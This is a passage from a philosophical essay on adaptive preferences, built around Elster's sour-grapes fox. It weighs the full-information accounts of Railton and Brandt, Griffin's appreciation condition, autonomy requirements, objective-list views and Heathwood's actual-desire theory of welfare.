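Railton's two selves raise a further problem. Suppose the informed fox loves grapes but must decide what it would want to want if it were in the place of the actual fox, which cannot reach any. A craving for grapes would only frustrate the actual fox, so the informed fox may prefer that it not have one. Railton lists the availability of various liquids among the facts that determine Lonnie's interests. If no clear liquids had been available nearby, Lonnie-Plus would have had little reason to want Lonnie to crave them. If the informed fox does endorse the adaptation, it seems to follow that grapes are not good for the actual fox, since Railton defines a person's good by what the informed self would want that person to want.

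A defender of Railton can reply that wanting something and getting it are different, although they go together in Lonnie's case. The informed fox could advise against wanting grapes and still hope that someone brings a ladder. Railton leaves some room for this by distinguishing *a* good for a person from *the* good for that person on balance. Like Harsanyi's caviar eater, the informed fox might also prefer to have both the grapes and the appetite, which would give a utilitarian a reason to buy the ladder. But this all assumes that the informed fox likes grapes. If it shares the resigned fox's low opinion of them even with full information, it will see no point in the ladder either.

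Shemmer points out that the informed self also needs some standard for its advice. If an informed self wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, we should conclude that it has a perverse desire to see the actual self suffer, not that hard work is good for the actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. Railton can answer that the informed self imagines being in the actual person's place, and so has its own fate to consider. Even so, an informed fox that cares most about peace of mind will approve of the resignation, while one that cares most about the pleasures of eating may want the ladder badly enough to put up with some craving in the meantime. Railton's account gives no reason to trust one over the other.

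Elster wanted to correct the resigned fox's preference and leave the self-trained fox's alone, but neither test reliably does that. Brandt's might even do the reverse. The self-trained fox has worked to keep its mind off grapes, so repeatedly picturing their taste might revive the craving. Its preference would then count as irrational, while the resigned fox's would pass if it were stubborn enough to survive the same exercise. Railton's informed fox would probably approve of the self-training, since the craving was making the fox miserable and the grapes were out of reach, but the same considerations favour the resigned fox's indifference. An informed self would know that the two foxes came to their preferences differently, but it would not have to give that difference any weight.

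### Whether exposure justifies a change

Don Loeb objected in 1995 that exposure to information may cause a change in someone's desires without justifying it. A man who spends months picturing every disease in a medical encyclopaedia might lose interest in food, company and work without discovering anything wrong with them. Piper similarly argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation and so ends up distinguishing psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

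Piper considers another reading of Brandt, on which a desire survives the treatment only because the person recognises that it is rational. This reading would answer Loeb, but it requires a standard of rationality independent of the test, and Brandt designed the test to avoid needing one.

Railton has a better reply. He concedes that perhaps neither reason nor logic requires people to adjust their desires to their beliefs, but observes that if people became vividly convinced that they would not want to want something after full reflection, they would presumably take this as a reason against pursuing it. The informed self in his account can also see when information has had a merely depressing effect, and can want the actual man to keep his appetite. This works only if the depression has not also impaired the informed self's judgement.

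Loeb's point also applies to good results. Suppose picturing grapes for hours did revive the resigned fox's appetite. The exercise may have reminded the fox of something valuable it had stopped noticing, or it may have worked like the smell of a bakery, which makes people hungry without teaching them anything about bread.

### Whether anyone could know every life

Connie Rosati, whose argument Norlin (1995) summarises in a review, questions whether an informed self has any authority over the actual person. A tactless woman's informed self must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how her remarks hurt them. If the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive person wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would.

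Rosati's argument assumes that a person's good must connect with what that person can care about. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments she gives for this assumption and finds that none succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to her instead by including people's ideals among their motivations. A tactless woman who would like to be kinder then has a reason to listen to her informed self. Shemmer notes that Rosati herself accepts that the informed self's reactions can have authority if they address the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view.

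Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self is possible. People can compare ice creams because eating one does not change them much, but some lives can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness from the inside would have to be so changeable, she thinks, that no stable personality would be left to prefer either. Sobel had raised the related difficulty that nobody can compare all the first kisses they might have had, because after a few, the rest would no longer feel like first kisses.

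Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such a self to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead appeal to what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. That is enough for the foxes, since one fox can easily remember both wanting grapes and not wanting them, but it may not be enough for a woman who has built her life around having few options. To compare that life with one of education and independence, her informed self would have to appreciate both from the inside, which is the kind of comparison Rosati thinks no single self could make.

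### Zhuang's trilemma

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Lonnie is too easy a case, because clear liquids are only a means to health. He imagines David, a miserable traveller for whom listening to music is good in itself. David is about to turn on the radio for some boring news, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell what the informed David would want the actual David to want. He considers three answers and finds none satisfactory.

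If outsiders cannot tell whether music is good for David, then his good seems to rest on what he thinks is good for him, which makes the account circular. If they can tell because he already loves music, then his good depends on his state of mind, and the account leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any. If they can tell because he would come to love music with full information, this gives no reason to the actual David, who may have no feeling for music.

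Railton has answers to the first two charges. There can be a fact about what the informed David would want even if nobody else can discover it. And Railton never claimed that a person's good is independent of their psychology. He counts Lonnie's existing tastes among the facts that determine Lonnie's interests, and requires only that those facts not depend on what anyone believes about them.

The charge about the actual David is more serious. Sobel would answer that we need not feel alienated from a good merely because we did not know we would like it. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, already has a connection with it. This answers Zhuang if David, like the inexperienced fox, has simply never had much exposure to music, but not if he knew music well and lost his taste for it after years without any.

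### The case for idealizing

David Enoch has asked why a theory that bases welfare on desires should idealize them at all. We change the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in improving it. Enoch argues that if desires determine what is good for us, there is likewise no obvious reason to improve them.

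Sobel answers that idealizing is meant to give people an accurate idea of their options. Someone with a false picture of an option in a sense wants only what they wrongly imagine it to be, not the option itself. He compares idealizing to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the taster has a clean palate and is equally hungry for each flavour. The organisers do not need to know beforehand which flavour should win.

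This is a good reason to correct the mistaken and inexperienced foxes, whose preferences are not really about grapes as they are, but it gives no reason to correct the resigned fox, whose indifference is about grapes as they are. Sobel's tasting also controls for hunger, and one could add a rule that the taster must be able to have whichever flavour they prefer. But the resigned fox's picture of grapes is equally accurate with or without a ladder, so we cannot use accuracy alone to decide whether to count its reaction with the ladder or its reaction without one.

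Fumagalli defends a more modest theory, that people's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He considers the fully informed ideal untenable, so he can accept many of Loeb's and Rosati's objections to it. On his theory, the information a preference needs may vary with the person and the choice, and a person's preferences may even be partly inconsistent. The theory is easier to apply than Railton's, and it still corrects the mistaken fox's preferences. It may also correct the inexperienced fox's, if the standard includes having tried a grape.

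Fumagalli mentions adaptation among the reasons critics give for rejecting people's actual preferences, but his requirements that preferences be informed and consistent do not exclude every adaptive preference. Without a ladder, the resigned fox may prefer blackberries to grapes and be indifferent between grapes and getting nothing. With a ladder, it may prefer grapes to blackberries. The fox is well informed both times, and its preferences at each time are consistent.

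## Griffin's informed desire and whether information is enough

None of the tests so far reliably corrects the resigned fox's preference, because the fox already knows the facts. James Griffin, an American philosopher who taught at Oxford, argued in *Well-Being* (1986) that a desire should reflect an appreciation of the thing desired as well as knowledge of the facts.

### What appreciation adds

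Griffin rejects the actual-desire theory because people can get what they want and be worse off. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005), which argues against him, notes that he calls this objection "overwhelming". The usual remedy is to count informed desires instead, but Griffin thinks that Brandt made "informed" too easy to satisfy. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), he borrows John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The man makes no logical error, and he still wants to count the grass even though he accepts that nobody is interested and that the totals are useless. Griffin doubts that fulfilling this desire would in itself improve the man's life, although it might spare him the tension of a thwarted obsession.

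Griffin therefore counts only desires "formed by appreciation of the nature of" their objects. According to Skelton's *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )* (2011), such appreciation requires sound logic, the relevant facts (though not necessarily all of them) and "insight and subtle, perspicuous concepts". Griffin also measures a desire's strength by where its object would rank for someone who appreciated all the alternatives, so a craving may feel overwhelming and still be weak in his sense.

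A desire passes Brandt's test, whatever its origin, if it survives reflection on the facts. Griffin also considers what the desire is based on. Suppose a woman came to want to play the piano only because her parents drilled the wish into her, and the wish survives any amount of reflection. It passes Brandt's test, but it passes Griffin's only if it is now based on something she hears in the music.

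Griffin did not think appreciating everything would be practical, or that it would always help. He pointed out that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate, because he might need the training to benefit from it.

### Four foxes and the nature of grapes

Griffin's test easily corrects the preference of the mistaken fox, which cannot appreciate grapes while it thinks they are sour. The inexperienced fox lacks the experience it needs to appreciate grapes until it tastes one. Giving it some grapes benefits it if foxes like them at once, but if grapes are an acquired taste, like caviar, the fox also needs training to appreciate them.

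Griffin's wording, unlike Brandt's, offers a way to correct the resigned fox's preference. The fox knows what grapes are like, so in one sense it appreciates them as well as any fox could. But the height of the vine is a fact about the fox's situation, not about the nature of grapes. If the fox ranks grapes low because they are out of reach, its ranking does not come from appreciating grapes, however much it knows about them.

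This argument disqualifies the fox's indifference without assuming that grapes are good for it, but it does not settle what the fox would want instead. Two foxes with the same knowledge of grapes may have different tastes, so the nature of grapes alone cannot determine which taste this fox would have had if the vine had been lower. The argument also disqualifies too much, since the self-trained fox likewise gave up grapes because it could not get them.

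A bolder reading of "appreciation" might hold that to appreciate grapes is to see how good they are, so a fox that knows them well and remains indifferent has failed to see something. That gives a utilitarian a reason to buy the ladder. But this reading uses the goodness of the grapes to explain why the fox ought to want them, while a desire theorist is supposed to hold that they are good because the fox wants them.

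### Whether this is still a desire theory

Griffin largely accepts this consequence. He writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that under the stiffer standard, the mere occurrence of a desire matters much less and the nature of its object matters much more. He then suggests that well-being consists in having good things, which philosophers could list.

Griffin has a second reason for wanting a list. Any decent person hopes that people in the twenty-fifth century will flourish, and may do so while fully appreciating what flourishing is. But their flourishing will not make the life of someone who hoped for it centuries earlier go better. Griffin can exclude such desires by saying that their fulfilment does not fall under any heading on the list.

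Griffin's 1986 book is harder to classify. In it, he argues that desire and understanding are so closely bound together that neither comes first. He also lists the goods he expects informed people to want: deep personal relations, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment, and what he calls the components of human existence, which include autonomy, liberty and basic capabilities. How much of each is best for a person depends on their tastes and capacities. Griffin allows that autonomy, though valuable to everyone, might make a particular person so anxious that he would be better off without it.

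Griffin does not let people's desires decide what goes on the list of goods. He writes of accomplishment that "anyone who fails to recognize it as valuable lacks understanding". Skelton objects that it is arbitrary to respect individual differences when setting the balance of goods but ignore them when choosing the goods, and concludes that Griffin's theory shares the faults of the objective lists he rejected. Fumagalli still cites Griffin as a source for informed-preference theories. This fits Griffin's definition of welfare, but his response to someone unmoved by accomplishment is objectivist, because no fact about that person's desires could show it to be wrong.

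For deprived people, this may be the most useful part of Griffin's account. Grapes are not on his list, and a fox that enjoys its blackberries may already have plenty of enjoyment. A woman who has lost interest in education and independence is missing several of the things he lists. Griffin can say that she is worse off than she thinks, and that some arrangements that suit most people might not suit her.

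In *Well-Being, Adaptation and Human Limitations* (2006), a chapter in a volume edited by Serena Olsaretti, Mozaffar Qizilbash examines how far adaptation threatens informed desire theories. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum had used adaptation to argue for the capability approach, which assesses how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Qizilbash adds a constraint from Griffin's later work, that a theory should respect the limits on how much people can calculate, learn and remember. This constraint favours Griffin's demand for relevant facts over Railton's demand for all of them. But if Elster is right that people find constant frustration intolerable, then it is also a human limitation that people cannot go on wanting what they cannot have. A woman who appreciated schooling as well as anyone could might still stop wanting it after enough years without any prospect of it.

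### Requiring autonomy

If information cannot correct a woman's preferences, the fault may lie in how she formed them. L. W. Sumner (1996) develops this idea in a theory of happiness rather than desire. He holds that people are doing well when they are happy with their lives and their happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. We defer to a woman's judgement of her own life because it is hers. If others have trained her to judge by standards that suit them, deferring to her amounts to deferring to them. Giving her more facts will not help, because she will judge them by the same standards.

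The resigned fox gave up because the vine was high, not because anyone trained it to, so whether it lacks autonomy depends on what autonomy is. Elster thinks the fox lacks autonomy, but on Colburn's test of covert influence it may not.

Elster's tentative test is that a change in the feasible set, the options available, should never reverse a strict preference. This test at least gives definite results. A resigned fox fails it if getting a ladder reverses its ranking of grapes and blackberries, but a fox so resigned that no ladder would revive its appetite passes. The test therefore detects shallow adaptation more readily than deep adaptation, a fault it shares with Brandt's test. Elster offered it only as a partial criterion, and passing it does not show that a preference is autonomous.

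Even if a better test identified every non-autonomous preference, a theorist would still have to either erase those preferences or replace them. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that both are mistakes. Suppose a woman has come to love her evening tea because she could afford no other pleasure. If her love of tea is erased, she loses nothing when the tea runs out, and a correction meant to reveal her deprivation hides part of it. Replacing her preferences with those she would have formed in freer conditions may be no better. In those conditions she might have wanted a career in a distant city, but at sixty she might hate to be sent there. As with Griffin's caviar, what would have been good for the person she might have become need not be good for her.

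Sumner's condition is more convincing as a warning about testimony. It seems right that if a woman's contentment is not autonomous, her saying that she is content does not settle how well she is doing. But a utilitarian needs to know how well she is doing, and the condition leaves that open.

### Objective goods

In 1999 Richard Arneson raised a worry that applies even to fully autonomous desires. If a good life is one in which desires are satisfied, then anyone who wants a good life has reason to want whatever is easiest to get. On this view, the fox should not only give up grapes but also develop a passion for pebbles, which are everywhere. Most people would think that such a fox had cleverly improved its mood but had still missed out on a lot.

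An objectivist can explain why the resigned fox is worse off without grapes, unless blackberries serve it just as well. Some things are good for foxes, including the pleasures of eating well, and wanting less of them does not make them less good. The ladder is therefore worth buying even though the fox has not asked for one. Laundering could not supply this reason to buy the ladder, and Griffin supplied it only by relying on the value of the object.

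Griffin himself thought a drawback of objective lists was that they seem to ignore people's tastes. Heathwood adds that nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so a desire theorist can explain why these look like universal goods. Heathwood also considers a strange person who truly has no interest in them, and finds it at least as plausible that they would not benefit this person as that they would.

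His reply is persuasive about someone who was always strange, but less so about a person who used to love company and lost interest after years of isolation. Yet a desire theorist who looks only at present desires must treat the two alike. So must an objectivist, who holds that both are worse off for lacking friendship. An objectivist also has to say that the self-trained fox loses the pleasure of grapes just as the resigned one does, although mastering a craving might count as an accomplishment and make up for some of the loss.

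A hybrid theorist counts a good thing as a benefit only if the person also wants or enjoys it. On this view, putting grapes in front of an indifferent fox would achieve nothing, while a ladder that brought back its appetite would help. The view avoids forcing goods on people, but it still implies that someone whose appetite will never return loses nothing by going without.

### Counting the desires people have

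Heathwood defends the actual-desire theory by first distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Drinking will make him ill and frustrate many of his later desires, so on balance it is bad for him. Heathwood asks us to compare the man's life with and without the drink, up to just before the illness would begin. Over that period, he is better off if he drinks. The theory can therefore explain why he should not drink without idealizing his desires.

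Heathwood takes a similar view of desires with dubious origins. In one example, a sleepless man watches advertisements all night until he longs for a vacuum device that cuts hair. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets its object, so the purchase does the man no good if his longing has gone by the time the device arrives. If the device delights him and continues to do so, he has benefited. Heathwood writes that an objectionable origin is "not on its own enough to make the desire itself defective".

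These cases involve people who want the wrong things, whereas the foxes fail to want something good. We can still apply Heathwood's scoring to the foxes. A satisfied desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare, a frustrated one subtracts its intensity, and an absent one has no effect. Suppose a fox wants blackberries with an intensity of 3 and grapes, when it wants them at all, with an intensity of 8.

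| Invented figures | Grapes | Blackberries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craves grapes, no ladder | −8 | +3 | −5 |
| Resigned, no ladder | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Ladder, appetite restored | +8 | +3 | 11 |

Resignation improves the fox's life, but a ladder would improve it more. The reason to buy the ladder comes entirely from desires the fox will actually have once the ladder is there. Lemaire argues that a theory without idealization can explain why the welfare of people who have adapted should not be restricted to fulfilling their adapted attitudes. The last row of the table suggests one such explanation. It also shows that contentment can hide room for improvement, since a fox with no complaints at 3 could be at 11.

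Elster's comparison across changes of taste needed a common zero, and the scoring also provides one by defining zero as a life with no desires satisfied or frustrated. It is still hard to tell whether an intensity of 8 before the change is the same as an intensity of 8 after it.

The result can differ between the self-trained fox and the resigned one if the self-trained fox still has a desire to be free of its craving. If that desire has an intensity of 9, the fox without a ladder has 3 from blackberries and 9 from its freedom, a total of 12. If a ladder brings the craving back, the fox has 11 from its food but loses 9 for the unwanted craving, which leaves 2. Elster wanted to leave this fox alone, and here its own desires are the reason to do so. If the fox minded the craving only because it could not reach the grapes, its desire to be free of the craving may lapse once it has a ladder.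 The totals would then be 12 without the ladder and 11 with it, and the case against the ladder would be slight.

Adding up satisfied desires also has an unwelcome consequence. Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and will always get one. By this count the offer is excellent, though Parfit expects few people to accept it. Anyone who thinks that creating a desire and then satisfying it is a benefit in the ladder case has to explain why it isn't one here.

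Heathwood considers counting only the desires that people want to have, or only their desires about their lives as a whole, but many people and most animals have no such desires. His more promising suggestion is to count a desire only when its object appeals to the person, rather than merely moving the person to get it. The addict feels driven to take a drug that holds no appeal, whereas the fox finds grapes delicious. This distinguishes the ladder from the syringe, but it does not resolve Arneson's pebble example, because pebbles would appeal to a fox that had cultivated a real passion for them. A defender of actual desires has to accept that such a fox is doing very well. Heathwood accepts results of this kind, and points out that we can still criticise odd desires on moral or aesthetic grounds.

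He is less confident about adaptation itself. He concedes that adapting to a bad situation seems unfortunate and that the theory may be unable to explain why. The figures explain why when the fox's appetite would return. But if its appetite is gone for good, the ladder adds nothing, and only an objectivist can say that the fox is missing anything.

### Doubts about the category

Harriet Baber thinks that philosophers greatly overestimate how common adaptive preferences are. Nussbaum argues that preference theorists cannot criticise unjust institutions, because deprived people's preferences have been deformed to fit those institutions. Baber replies that the people Nussbaum describes mostly do not prefer their conditions to better ones. They make the best of the few options they have, and would choose differently if they had more and knew about them. A woman who accepts low pay without protest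 may only have concluded that protest is useless. We think she is badly off because she is not living the life she would prefer, and a preference theorist would say the same.

Baber also considers people who have really acquired a taste for bad conditions. She thinks they are usually better off if they get what they have come to like. If they are still badly off, it is because they cannot get something they themselves would regard as better.

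Whether the resigned fox is one of Baber's misdescribed cases depends on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose when both options are available, a fox that would climb a ladder for grapes has preferred grapes all along. Its preference is unsatisfied but doesn't need correcting. If a preference is how the fox ranks things now, the fox has lost its preference for grapes, and the ladder would create a new one. The dispositional reading is natural for choices between foods, because a fox at the foot of a ladder can have either food. It works less well for Elster's farm labourer, whose choice would depend on where he was living at the time.

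Dale Dorsey doubts that the adaptive origin of a preference explains anything about its bearing on welfare. Suppose a boy who grows too tall to be a jockey takes up rowing and comes to love it more than he ever loved horses. His options shaped his preference without his intending it, but nobody would discount his love of rowing. If adaptation is harmless here, something else must be wrong in the cases that trouble us, such as a missing pleasure, an unmet need or an injustice. The resigned fox's problem is probably that it goes without something it would enjoy, which would be equally true if it had lost its appetite through illness.

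Terlazzo keeps the category of adaptive preferences but denies that such a preference must be simply good or bad for the person who has it. Some experiences transform what people care about. After such a change, the objects of a woman's adapted preferences may be better for her than the things she would have wanted otherwise, because those things would not suit the person she has become. Even so, before the change, it may have been better for her to undergo a different transformation. Terlazzo thinks this holds whether welfare consists in mental states, satisfied desires, objective goods or the development of human capacities.

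Her view adds little in the case of the resigned fox. The fox would want the grapes again if it had a ladder, so they would be good for it from either standpoint. Her view matters more for a woman who has built her life around having few options and would no longer want a different life. A government could respect the life this woman has now while making sure that her daughters do not have to adapt as she did.
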